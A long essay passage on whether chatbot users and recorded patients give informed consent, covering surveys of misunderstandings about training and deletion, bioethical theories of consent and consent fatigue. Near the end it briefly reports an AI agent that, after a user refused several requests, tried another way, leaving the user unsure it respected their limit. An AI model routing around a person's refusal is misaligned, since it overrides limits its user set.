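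For the training switch, participants chose between three outcomes. Just over half (54.0%) correctly said the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. More than a third (36.0%) thought the model would also lose what it had learned, and 10.0% thought the company would keep training on their data regardless.

Some of the 54.0% who answered correctly must have guessed. If everyone who didn't know had picked at random among the three answers, only about 31% would have known the right one. That estimate is crude because one wrong answer was much more popular than the other, which also suggests that many people really believe opting out works retroactively.

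Participants made a similar mistake about deletion. When asked about deleting all chats, 31.8% expected the model to lose what it had learned from them immediately, and another 20.8% expected this to happen later, mostly within days. Only 47.4% said it would never happen. The answers about deleting an account were almost the same. "Never" is essentially right, although companies do eventually retire old models. Most participants (76.4%) also expected the company to erase the chats themselves immediately, although OpenAI, for example, allows itself up to 30 days.

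Elsewhere in the survey, almost all of the same people (98.1%) agreed that information could remain in a model after someone had deleted the original, yet about half had expected deletion to remove it. They may have thought this could happen in general but not on the page in front of them, or they may have agreed because the warning sounded plausible. A company that asks its users "Did you know that this can happen?" will therefore probably overestimate how well they can predict what a button does.

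These mistakes matter because they lead users to think they have more control than they do. Someone who thinks she can take back a confession later has less reason to withhold it now. The sample was small and came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so the exact percentages could easily be off by several points, but the error would have to be much larger for the misunderstanding to be rare.

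Many regular chatbot users do not know that companies can train models on their data, or that they can opt out. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly, identified from a sample of 3,270 people that closely matched the country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these users, only 35.8% knew that companies could use their data to train a model, while 53.8% did not know and 10.5% believed that companies did not use it. Just 14.1% knew that they could opt out.

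A much higher share of participants in Malki and colleagues' survey, 75.8%, said they had heard of companies using chats to train models. Grosse and Ebert did their fieldwork in June and July 2024, and awareness may have spread since. The wording probably matters too. Malki's team first defined training for participants, because some people in a pilot had not known what it was, then described the practice and asked whether they had heard of it. People can recognise a description without having thought about whether it applies to them. The two surveys' results are closer on the opt-out, which only 28.9% of Malki's 211 participants knew about and 15 had used.

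Even fewer people know that company staff may read their chats than know about training. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 39.8% had heard of this practice, although 91.0% thought it possible once they saw it described. Most users seem ready to believe it but apparently haven't been told, which better disclosure could probably fix. The false belief that deleting data also removes it from the model is harder to correct, because people would have to give up an idea of deletion that works well enough for files and photographs.

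Evidence about memory features is more limited. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Some thought memory lasted for only one conversation. Others thought it worked by adding their chats to the model's training data. A few came close to the truth, which is that software extracts points worth keeping and stores them separately. Many admitted they didn't know how it worked. One of the confused participants was an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

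The belief that memory ends with the conversation is the most worrying of these, because it could lead someone to start a new chat to leave an embarrassing subject behind. It is wrong for ChatGPT with memory switched on, but it was once true of many chatbots. Several participants also used other products, so some may have been accurately describing the ones they knew. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted, according to a January 2026 help page that *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reproduces. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many people held each belief, and 18 interviews are too few to give a reliable rate.

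People are also unsure how to delete what they have told a chatbot. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women who had used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. All were unsure about some part of what companies did with their data. Their ideas for deleting it included changing the settings, contacting customer support, closing the browser and asking the chatbot. One woman imagined typing "Delete" but said she would have little confidence in the result.

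*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact does not remove it. Deleting the message that contained the fact isn't always enough either, because later replies may repeat it or let someone work it out. For example, if a user mentions her city and the chatbot then recommends restaurants there, the recommendations still reveal where she lives after she deletes the original message.

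### Why comfort is a poor substitute

Many researchers survey users about how informed, worried or protected they feel. In *From Awareness to Practice*, for example, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 American chatbot users to rate how well informed they felt about privacy measures, and found low awareness of privacy policies. Such ratings give some indication of users' confidence, but Bertoli's patients show that confidence can differ greatly from knowledge.

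Survey respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) disagreed on average that their chats would stay private. But someone can have this doubt without knowing whether the threat comes from a hacker, an employee or a trained model, so they may not know which setting would help.

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant read descriptions of four of nine privacy controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel. Participants expected to feel much more protected by a button for deleting conversations than by a switch for opting out of training. The odds of a higher protection rating were a quarter as large for the switch.

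This may be another case of people trusting deletion too much, but only in part. Some participants admitted that they couldn't judge the training switch because they didn't know how training worked. Others worried about a spouse or friend picking up their phone, which the delete button helps with and the training switch doesn't. A rating of how protected someone feels can't distinguish a mistake about the technology from a sensible choice about a different threat.

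The study probably also understates confusion. After each description, participants had to pick the control's correct definition from several options, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. This was reasonable for a study of attitudes, since ratings of a misunderstood control are of little use, but it removed the people most likely to misunderstand a real settings page.

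### What recorded patients know

Studies of AI scribes have mostly measured comfort too. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 patients in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the main questions, only 6 said they understood ambient AI very well, while 20 said "somewhat", 20 said "not really" and 8 said "not at all". Yet 29 were comfortable with the AI listening to their consultation, and 26 said they would be likely to opt in.

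At least 23 of the 29 comfortable patients must therefore have rated their own understanding below "very well". Patients trusted their doctors to use the tool properly somewhat more than they trusted the health system to protect their data, and someone may reasonably rely on a doctor without knowing how the software works. But trusting the doctor is not evidence that they knew where the recording would go. The questionnaire did not test whether they knew, so even the low figures for understanding are self-ratings and could be too high.

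Patients who had already heard of ambient AI were no more willing to opt in than those who had not. But the researchers surveyed so few people that they could have missed anything but a large difference. They also used a convenience sample, and patients completed the questionnaire before their appointment, so the researchers could not measure what patients would have learned from a doctor's explanation.

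Larger surveys also leave unclear how much patients understand of what they agree to. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) surveyed 9,171 patients at UC Davis Health in California about their perceptions before the hospital system introduced a scribe. The Stanford study *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* included no questions specifically about privacy or trust. In the NYU study by Lawrence and colleagues, many patients changed their answers when given extra information, but this does not prove that they understood it.

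None of these studies checked patients' answers against the facts. A basic test at the end of a visit would take a minute. It would ask patients whether the company keeps the recording, for how long, and whether it may use the recording for its own purposes. Some clinics would first have to find out the answers. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* suggests that when a doctor can't answer such questions, a patient may go through the consent procedure without really being informed.

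### Mistaking research for care

The most studied misunderstanding in medical research is the therapeutic misconception, a participant's mistaken belief that the study is designed for their own treatment. A woman with cancer might join a trial that compares two drugs. She understands most of the consent form, including that the trial is research and that she can leave. But she assumes that her doctor picked the drug most likely to help her, when a computer assigned it at random.

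Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that Schumacher and colleagues (2017) studied 50 American cancer patients, all of whom knew that they were in a research study. But patients did not realise that the treatment was experimental rather than standard, and only 20% understood that its benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

Estimates of how common the misconception is depend on its definition. Nguyen and colleagues counted people who did not realise that success was uncertain, and found a pooled rate of 37.6%, with a wide margin of error (about 27% to 50%). Their definition is narrower than the usual one. It would miss the woman in the example if she knew that her drug might fail but still believed that her doctor had chosen it for her. Misconceptions were more common in phase I trials, which mainly test a drug's safety and dose and give participants the least reason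 to expect a benefit.

AI users might make a similar mistake. They might know that a company trains on their chats but think the training is part of the service they receive, as if the chatbot were getting to know them. This would be an easy mistake to make, because a memory feature does use a person's words to serve that person. The belief is also partly true, since users benefit when a later model is better, but each user would get nearly all of that benefit even if they refused to let the company train on their chats.

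This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mostly scattered remarks. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues wasn't sure whether training "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", and the researchers report that others were also unsure. Their description of the control may have added to the confusion. It referred to training "the chatbot's AI model", which a reader could easily take to mean her own chatbot, though the researchers based their wording on that of real products. A woman in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* expected the chatbot to give her "more liberal" information after her questions. She may have meant training, but she could also have been describing memory correctly.

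The lack of concern about training fits the hypothesis too. Of the ten scenarios that Malki and colleagues described, training worried people least, with 73.9% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. The researchers suspect that participants had a vague idea of companies using data to improve an app, and did not think about what a model might memorise. But people who understand training might not mind it either, so this result can't confirm the hypothesis.

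Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, 24 participants saw training as a company making money from their feelings rather than as something done for their benefit, and one complained of "giving out valuable data for free". Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed mistook memory for training, and feared that a feature meant for them was helping to train a model for everyone.

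A survey described in noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* found that only 7% of 1,000 Meta users in Germany wanted the company to use their data for AI, and 27% had not heard of its plans. If most people saw AI training as a personal service, more of them would presumably want it. However, noyb is a privacy group that opposes Meta's plans, and it commissioned the survey. The question also concerned personal data in general, which people may see differently from a chat they started to get help.

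Some users are confused about whom training serves, but these studies didn't measure how many, and users err in both directions. A direct test would be to ask people who know about training what would happen to their own chatbot if they switched training off. If many of them expected the chatbot to forget their preferences or give them worse answers, the parallel with medicine would be good.

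## Whether consent fails when people do not understand

If Ana allows training because she thinks the chatbot will get to know her, she has misunderstood something important, but her consent may still be valid. People sign mortgages they have only half read and move in together without knowing what living together will be like, and most of us still think they have consented. Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand for her consent to be valid.

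### The standard view

On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, a person gives valid consent only if she understands everything the other party must disclose. In research, this means that participants must understand the same facts that researchers must explain. The view is natural because disclosure seems meant to help people decide, and facts they don't understand can't help them.

Official guidance agrees. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, a physician must make sure that a person has understood the information before asking for consent. The standard view doesn't require perfect understanding. For risks, it might be enough to know roughly how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

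Even so, if consent fails when people do not understand, many people in ordinary trials have not validly consented, because only about half of trial participants understand randomisation. Most ethicists regard research on competent adults without their consent as a grave wrong. Yet few demand that trials stop until every participant has passed a test of understanding, as they presumably would if they believed this wrong was so common.

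Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) asked a panel of experts what people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples for research. The panel agreed on a set of facts, then learned that a third of potential participants still didn't understand all of them after the researchers had gone over the information again and retested them. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood. Many of these experts could not reconcile their reluctance with their own views on consent.

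### Two trials of one drug

Millum and Bromwich think the standard view is mistaken, and they use two cases to show why. A researcher asks a man to take an experimental drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, nobody knows about C or D. The researcher tells the man about A and B and warns that there may be unknown risks. He understands this and agrees. The second case is the same except that the researcher knows about C and doesn't tell him.

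His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, even though he understands the same facts in both and C is just as dangerous to him. The difference must therefore lie in what the researcher did.

A defender of the standard view could say that the man must understand whatever the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. This gives the right answer in both cases but doesn't explain why it is right. Understanding is supposed to matter because it lets people protect their interests or decide by their own values, and the man can do neither any better in the first case than in the second. Requiring him to understand whatever he could have found out seems too strict. Suppose an acquaintance has read an unpublished study that reports risk C. The man could have learned about C by asking, but it would be odd if his not knowing about it invalidated his consent to a researcher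 who had no access to the study.

The two cases show that a person can validly consent without knowing about a serious risk, and that it matters why he doesn't know. They don't settle a third case, in which the researcher explains risk C clearly but the man doesn't take it in. This case is the most similar to someone misreading a settings page. To settle it, Millum and Bromwich need an account of what disclosure is for and what a person has to understand.

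### Disclosure as a limit on control

In their account, someone who withholds a relevant fact takes control of another person's decision, much as someone who makes a threat does. To avoid this, a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it.

A researcher can wrong a patient by withholding information, even without meaning any harm. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) discusses a 1963 experiment in which researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients at a Brooklyn hospital. The physician who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity. The researchers didn't use the word "cancer" with the patients because they thought it would frighten them needlessly. But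 if they expected the word to frighten patients, they had reason to think it would affect whether patients consented.

Researchers can also control a decision without withholding any information, for example by explaining a study in English to someone who speaks only Spanish, or by burying the risks in jargon. They therefore have to give participants a fair opportunity to understand, but they don't have to make sure that participants take it. In one of Bromwich and Millum's examples, Dawn wants to join an asthma study that pays up to $260. The consent form is easy to read, but she gets bored within two minutes, goes back to watching television, and later signs without admitting that she hasn't read it. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be perfectly valid, although she may have made a poor decision.

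### The three things a person must understand

Consent still requires some understanding. If a doctor asks to take a patient's blood and the patient thinks she is asking about the traffic, his yes does not give her permission to take it. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that a person has to understand only three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to.

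The third is the hardest to specify, because any act can be described in many ways. Millum and Bromwich choose the description of what consent newly permits the other party to do. A patient who lets a doctor "draw" his blood has to know that she will put a needle in his arm and remove some blood. If he thinks she wants to draw a picture of it, he has not consented. He doesn't have to understand the risks or the purpose, just as a woman can lend a friend her car for an hour without knowing why he needs it.

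They test this on a harder case. Vincent agrees to let his doctor put "a needle" into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind used for blood tests, but the doctor uses a much larger one. The consent form describes the larger needle accurately, and Vincent would have refused if he had known. Whether his consent is valid depends on what each of them meant by "needle". If Vincent took it to mean any medical needle, he has permitted the large one, even if it surprises him. If he took it to mean only the thin kind while the doctor meant the large one, they failed to communicate and he has permitted neither.

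These conditions are easy to meet, so they might let researchers enrol people in dangerous trials they barely understand. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and is joining an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window during the explanation, and although he knows that surgeons will open his skull, he probably doesn't grasp how dangerous this is. They agree that it seems wrong to enrol him, but if the explanation was clear, they don't think the problem is invalid consent. Researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, which becomes stronger as the stakes rise. This duty is weak for a biobank, which may be why Beskow and Weinfurt's experts hesitated to turn people away.

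### Sreenivasan's narrower argument

Gopal Sreenivasan had already separated disclosure from understanding in 2003. In the abstract of a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he argues that the standard view makes three mistakes: it treats the aspiration that participants understand as a minimum standard, it makes investigators wholly responsible for participants' understanding, and it would shut down many otherwise ethical studies.

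In *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Bromwich (2014) responds to an argument about approved trials, beyond the first phase of testing, that are good for the participant even without counting benefits to others. According to the original argument, a participant can misjudge the risks and benefits of such a trial without harm to her clinical interests, because the trial already serves them. Bromwich replies that very few trials meet this condition, since research usually adds scans, blood tests or biopsies that do nothing for the patient. In the few that do, patients who believe that their care is aimed at their own good are right, so they have no therapeutic misconception for the argument to excuse.

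The argument would not help an AI company either, because training adds some risk for a user, and she would lose almost no benefit by refusing. The company could still use Sreenivasan's more general point that it should aim for understanding but does not have to guarantee it.

### Dougherty's refugee

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, agrees that people can give valid consent without understanding everything they should be told, but he thinks they need to understand more than Millum and Bromwich require. In his main example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the shelter, but this would crush the refugee's foot. The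 two share no language. The medic uses gestures to suggest moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows what the medic is offering to do, so the consent seems to meet Millum and Bromwich's conditions. Dougherty argues that it is still invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead.

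Millum and Bromwich could treat the refugee like Billy and say that the consent is valid but that the medic has a further duty of care. On both accounts, the medic should then consider the refugee's welfare. But if the medic simply relied on the gesture, the medic would lack permission on Dougherty's account, whereas on Millum and Bromwich's the medic would have permission but use it carelessly. Dougherty's answer seems better here, because the refugee has hardly had a chance to choose between the options.

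He still requires only that a person know about the major risks and benefits and the alternatives. She can take responsibility for not knowing lesser facts. Someone who chooses not to read the information sheet for a low-risk psychology study can't complain later that she didn't know what was in it. Someone who tries to understand a side effect and fails can accept it anyway if she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is.

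### A patient who still gets it wrong

Suppose a doctor gives an excellent explanation that has worked with many similar patients, but one patient still misunderstands a crucial risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for the view that consent exists to prevent abuses such as fraud. The doctor has deceived nobody, yet it seems clear that she should make some effort to explain again.

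Millum and Bromwich can say that she must do so because of her separate duty to help patients decide well. Their discussion of jargon suggests a second reply. Before the patient spoke, the doctor had good reason to think her explanation would work. Now she knows it hasn't, and if she carries on, she is relying on a mistake she could try to correct.

Dougherty's account of the duty is simpler. The person asking for consent must take reasonable steps to put the other person in a good position to choose, and what is reasonable depends on the evidence. A leaflet may be enough until someone says she doesn't understand it. He also thinks Bromwich and Millum overuse the idea of control. When a professor lazily writes a misleading course description, students can complain that it affected their choices, but the professor has neither controlled nor defrauded them.

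A doctor can't go on explaining forever to a patient who doesn't understand. In *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, Keren and Lev keep the standard view's core idea that disclosure is meant to prevent ignorance that undermines autonomy. But they think consent can survive poor understanding if the person knows she understands poorly and withholds judgement. On their view, a user who says "I don't really know what training is, but go ahead" would be in a better position to consent than one who is confidently wrong.

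### Ana accepts training

Suppose Ana's chatbot asks, "May we use your chats to train our models?" She taps "Yes" because she thinks the assistant will remember her epilepsy and give her better advice. The company has explained training clearly and has no reason to suspect her mistake.

On the standard view, her consent is invalid because the company had to tell her that training changes a model that serves other people, and she has not understood this. On Millum and Bromwich's view, the answer is less obvious. She knows that the company is asking for her consent and how to refuse, so the validity of her consent depends on whether she understands what she is consenting to.

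One could argue that she does consent, because she knows that the company will use her chats to improve its product and is mistaken only about who will benefit. She is like the woman who lends her car without knowing what the trip is for. If a mistake about who benefits were enough to invalidate consent, few agreements would be valid.

But Ana may think she agreed to a different act, letting the company keep notes about her for use in her own conversations, as a memory feature does. With training, reviewers may read her chats, and training changes the model that everyone uses. Someone who lets her secretary keep notes on her preferences has not agreed to let the secretary's agency put them in a manual for other secretaries. Companies also offer separate settings for memory and training, which would make little sense if agreeing to one meant agreeing to the other.

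Millum and Bromwich's theory can settle this only if we know which rights Ana has over her words. It requires a shared understanding of the parts of an act that would violate the person's rights if she had not agreed to them. If Ana has a right that strangers not read her chats, she needs to know that reviewers may read them, but not who benefits from the training. If she has a right that nobody use her private words to build something for others, she also needs to know that the model is for others. If training violates none of her rights, the company did not need her consent to it.

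If Ana has either right and believes that her words will stay within her own account, the second reading is better. Her mistake is then about what the company may do with her words, so her consent fails even on the less demanding view. The company also can't claim that she at least permitted it to keep notes, because she and the company meant different things, as Vincent and his doctor did, and she has therefore permitted neither.

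Consent may still be valid when someone is wrong only about what they will get out of it. Suppose Ben knows that a company will use many people's chats to change a model they all share, but he expects the new version to know him better. He understands what he is permitting, so his consent is valid by Millum and Bromwich's conditions. Dougherty might disagree, because Ben is wrong about a benefit and about what he would lose by refusing. But Dougherty also thinks that the threshold for understanding varies with the choice, and it is probably low for someone who mostly asks for recipes.

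The difference between Ana and Ben is whether they know whose chatbot will change. A user who doesn't mind whose chatbot changes can consent without knowing. In another of Dougherty's examples, a nurse tells a patient he is about to have a biopsy. The patient wrongly insists it will be a camera examination, but says he is happy to have either. His consent to the biopsy is valid even though he expects a camera examination.

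If Ana's consent is invalid, the company is not necessarily to blame. Millum and Bromwich discuss an example from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in which a man asks to borrow a woman's lawn blower and she says yes because she mishears "blower" as "mower". If he has no reason to suspect the mistake, he does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had asked to keep it for good, she would have reason to ask for it back once the mistake was discovered. Similarly, a company that had good reason to trust Ana's answer may have acted permissibly so far, but once it learns of the mistake, it should stop using her chats for training and delete its training copies.

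### A company that knows its screen misleads

Suppose the company tests the same screen on 1,000 users before launch, and all of them accept. When questioned, 600 turn out to believe, as Ana does, that the assistant will learn about them personally. After hearing a correct explanation, 150 of the 600 say they would have refused. Every sentence on the screen is true, and the company launches it unchanged.

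Bromwich and Millum describe a similar case, in which Dr Singh learns at a conference how common the therapeutic misconception is but continues enrolling patients in studies exactly as before. Bromwich and Millum argue that knowing how patients are likely to misunderstand gives her a new power over their decisions, and that if she ignores this knowledge, she fails in her duty to disclose. Millum and Bromwich later add that the danger of invalidating consent arises when better ways of communicating are available. The company could easily add, "This changes the model everyone uses. It does not help the assistant remember you."

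If the 1,000 answers were real agreements, the number of invalid ones would depend on what had gone wrong. Poor disclosure invalidates consent only when it changes the decision, so it would invalidate 150 agreements. But if the users were mistaken about the act itself, all 600 agreements would be invalid, including those from the 450 users who would have said yes to a clearer question, because predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their permission. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a man asks to borrow a friend's car and takes it before getting an answer. The friend has every right to be angry, even though the man correctly predicted that the answer would be yes.

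The company also couldn't claim to be innocently mistaken, as it could with Ana, because its own test suggests that any given yes is more likely than not to rest on a misunderstanding. Its record of who tapped the button doesn't show which ones do. On Dougherty's account, too, the test result changes which steps are reasonable, because the screen was good enough only while the company had reason to think people understood it.

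Bromwich and Millum distinguish a researcher who is carelessly ignorant from one who chooses not to learn a fact that she has reason to think would matter to participants. They argue that the second also exercises illegitimate control. By the same reasoning, a company that skips the test because it suspects what it would find is no better off than one that runs the test and ignores the result.

If the company rewrites the screen and only 50 of the next 1,000 users make the mistake, the two views differ again. Under the standard view, the company must still find those 50 people or do without their data. Millum and Bromwich would probably accept that it had given everyone a fair opportunity to understand. The 50 might still have given invalid consent, but the company could reasonably rely on any one user's yes until it had evidence that the user was mistaken.

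Gutmann Koch (2024) considers a similar choice in law. To take patients' comprehension into account, courts could ask either whether the patient understood or whether the physician made sure that she did. Gutmann Koch sees advantages in the first approach, partly because courts are less likely to confuse it with the duty to disclose. For a chatbot, the second seems more practical, because a court can't question millions of users but can ask to see the company's tests of whether users understood.

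## What happens when people are asked too often

A clearer consent screen helps only the people who read it, and many people have learned not to read them. Consent fatigue is the decline in attention to consent requests as people meet more of them. A request appears while someone is trying to do something else, clicking "Agree" makes it go away, and nothing bad happens. After a few hundred repetitions, people click without thinking. This matters mainly because the habit can carry over from trivial requests to serious ones. A request to train a model on someone's medical questions can look much like a request to store a cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a visitor.

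### How agreeing becomes a habit

The ethicists Ploug and Holm, in *Informed consent and routinisation*, say that consent has become routine when a person gives or refuses it as an unreflective, habitual act. (They use "consent fatigue" for nearly the opposite problem, in which people stop agreeing because researchers have asked them too many times.)

Their argument begins with a patient who is competent, understands the information and is under no pressure, so her consent meets all the usual conditions. Asking for her consent protects her autonomy because it gives her a chance to consider whether the procedure fits her plans and values. If she says yes out of habit, she doesn't take that chance, and asking her no longer protects her autonomy, however well the doctor phrased the question.

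The habit of agreeing may apply to a single repeated decision, as when a chronically ill patient agrees to the same blood test every month. It may also spread to decisions that differ, as when a pregnant woman agrees to several antenatal blood tests as if they were all alike. The second case is more serious because she may never have thought about the one test whose result could leave her with a painful choice. The chronically ill patient may have thought about the test the first time, and nothing has changed since.

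One objection to Ploug and Holm is that a person can decide once, with good reason, to agree to every request of a certain kind, and her later clicks then carry out that decision. They partly accept this. Someone who skips a company's terms because she has had good experiences with the company has still reflected on something, so they treat her consent as less routine than if she had skipped them because she is asked to read terms too often. But a standing decision covers only the kind of request she had in mind when she made it.

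Habit can also affect whether consent is valid. Dawn, the bored volunteer who signed the asthma study's form without reading it, knew she was joining a study. But a person who clicks "Agree" by reflex may not realise that she is giving anyone permission, and if she doesn't, then on Millum and Bromwich's account she hasn't given it.

Ploug and Holm asked 1,372 Danish internet users, not patients, whether they read the terms of six common types of service, including online banking, shopping and social networks. Sixty per cent did not read them for at least two of the six, and 10% did not read them for any. Fewer people read updates than read the original terms, with a gap of 36.5 percentage points for online shopping and 7.1 for health websites. Of those who explained why they didn't read the terms when installing software, 72% said that they had to read terms too often, that all terms were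 the same, or both. For health websites, 40% gave these reasons. People may therefore pay somewhat more attention when the subject is their health.

The researchers recruited mostly through Facebook and relied on self-reports. They suspect that some respondents claimed to read more than they did, in which case the problem is worse than the survey found. But many services change their terms without asking anyone to click, so some people may have missed the updates rather than ignored them. The survey also did not compare people who received many requests with people who received few, so it can't show that repetition caused the habit.

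A field experiment gives better evidence that the habit carries over from one request to another. Böhme and Köpsell, in *Trained to accept?* (2010), showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog, varying three of its features to make twelve versions (2 × 2 × 3). Polite requests and buttons that made the choice look voluntary lowered the chance that people consented, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would raise it. People agreed more readily the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the terms people must accept before they can install software.

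Böhme and Köpsell conclude that users were so used to dialogs offering no real choice that they blindly accepted anything similar. They separated considered answers from automatic ones by how long people took to answer and whether they opened the help page. They only presume that licence agreements taught users this habit, but it would be hard to explain otherwise why users agreed more often when a dialog looked like a licence agreement. The users had chosen a privacy tool, so they probably cared more than most people about what they agreed to.

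### The time it would take to read everything

People don't have time to read every request. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how long an American would need to read the policy of every website she visited, once a year. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated from audience figures that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online.

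The paper's low and high estimates for reading privacy policies were 181 and 304 hours. Its conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its calculations. Skimming would take 154 hours, based on the roughly 6.3 minutes people needed to find one basic fact in a policy, the company's street address.

The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. McDonald and Cranor scaled up weekly and monthly audience figures to a year by assuming that people return to the same sites from month to month about as much as from week to week. If people spend most of the year on a few favourites, the total is too high. Even a third of it would be 81 hours, about three times as long as the average American taxpayer then spent on a federal income tax return.

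The burden of reading privacy policies comes from the total time they take, which no single company controls, even if each policy takes only ten minutes. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues for similar reasons that express consent cannot scale.

### Whether more requests make it worse

If repetition wears down attention, people who see more requests should answer differently from people who see fewer. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) tested this with cookie banners. The researchers paid Americans to install a browser extension that showed its own banners during a week of ordinary browsing and enforced their answers where technically possible. Half the participants saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes, and the other half at most once every 60 minutes. The difference in frequency had no significant effect on their choices.

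This result counts against a simple version of consent fatigue, in which each extra request makes the next yes more likely. But the participants had probably clicked on thousands of banners before the study began, and a week with fewer banners may be too short to undo that. Fatigue is also a loss of attention, and the researchers compared choices, so they could have missed it in people who stopped reading but would have accepted anyway.

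Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and accepted all cookies 61% of the time. With neutral banners, only 30.8% of participants gave different answers on different websites. The others could have had a settled preference or been answering out of habit. When the extension varied the banners' design, the share who gave different answers rose to 68.9%, which suggests that many people's answers depended more on the banner's design than on the website.

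Other experiments suggest that the habit is hard to interrupt. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried highlighting buttons in colour, telling people what others had chosen, and adding a timer. None of these significantly changed which buttons the 167 participants clicked, though a sample of that size could miss a modest effect. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which most of the 228 participants agreed to all the consent requests they saw.

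Even people who know a lot about software have the same problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, because many agents ask for permission before they act. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 agent users, in which three said they read the prompts carefully and thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what would happen. For example, a prompt might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine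 but runs whatever code is in the file.

It is risky to treat a long record of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. Refusing can also seem pointless. One practitioner in the study turned down several requests, then watched the agent try another way and could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had set.

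### Nine hundred and twenty meetings

Suppose Ana's company starts recording meetings, and she attends four a day on 230 working days a year. If the software asks for her consent each time, she receives 920 requests a year. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she spends about 7.7 hours a year answering them. If she answers as quickly as people answer cookie banners, she spends less than two hours.

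The faster pace saves her most of a working day, but she almost certainly isn't thinking about her answers. This does no harm in most meetings, because neither the request nor her view of it has changed. But in one meeting in October she has to explain her epilepsy to someone from personnel. In another, an outside supplier runs the call, and its recorder has the same blue button but lets the supplier train a model on the transcript. She will probably agree to both out of habit. She has 920 chances to refuse, but being asked so often makes her less likely to notice the two she would want to use.

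### How often a clinic should ask

Patients receive far fewer requests than this, so clinics can choose more freely how often to ask. *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* (Ploug and Holm, 2012) examined a similar choice for Denmark's national medication database and found that how consent is built in affects patients' autonomy and control of information.

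Take a patient who makes twelve visits a year, spread over three clinics that all use ambient scribes.

| When each clinic asks | Requests in the first year | Requests in the second year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every visit | 12 | 12 | The question can become a formality |
| Once, at the first visit | 3 | 0 | She may forget, or the vendor's practices may change |
| Once a year | 3 | 3 | One answer covers both routine and sensitive visits |

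Doctors are more likely than patients to tire of consent requests. A patient who gets twelve a year is unlikely to be worn out by them, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day on 230 days a year makes 4,600, which takes about 38 hours at 30 seconds each. By the third month she may be asking as automatically as Ana clicks the button, and patients can usually tell when the doctor doesn't expect an answer.

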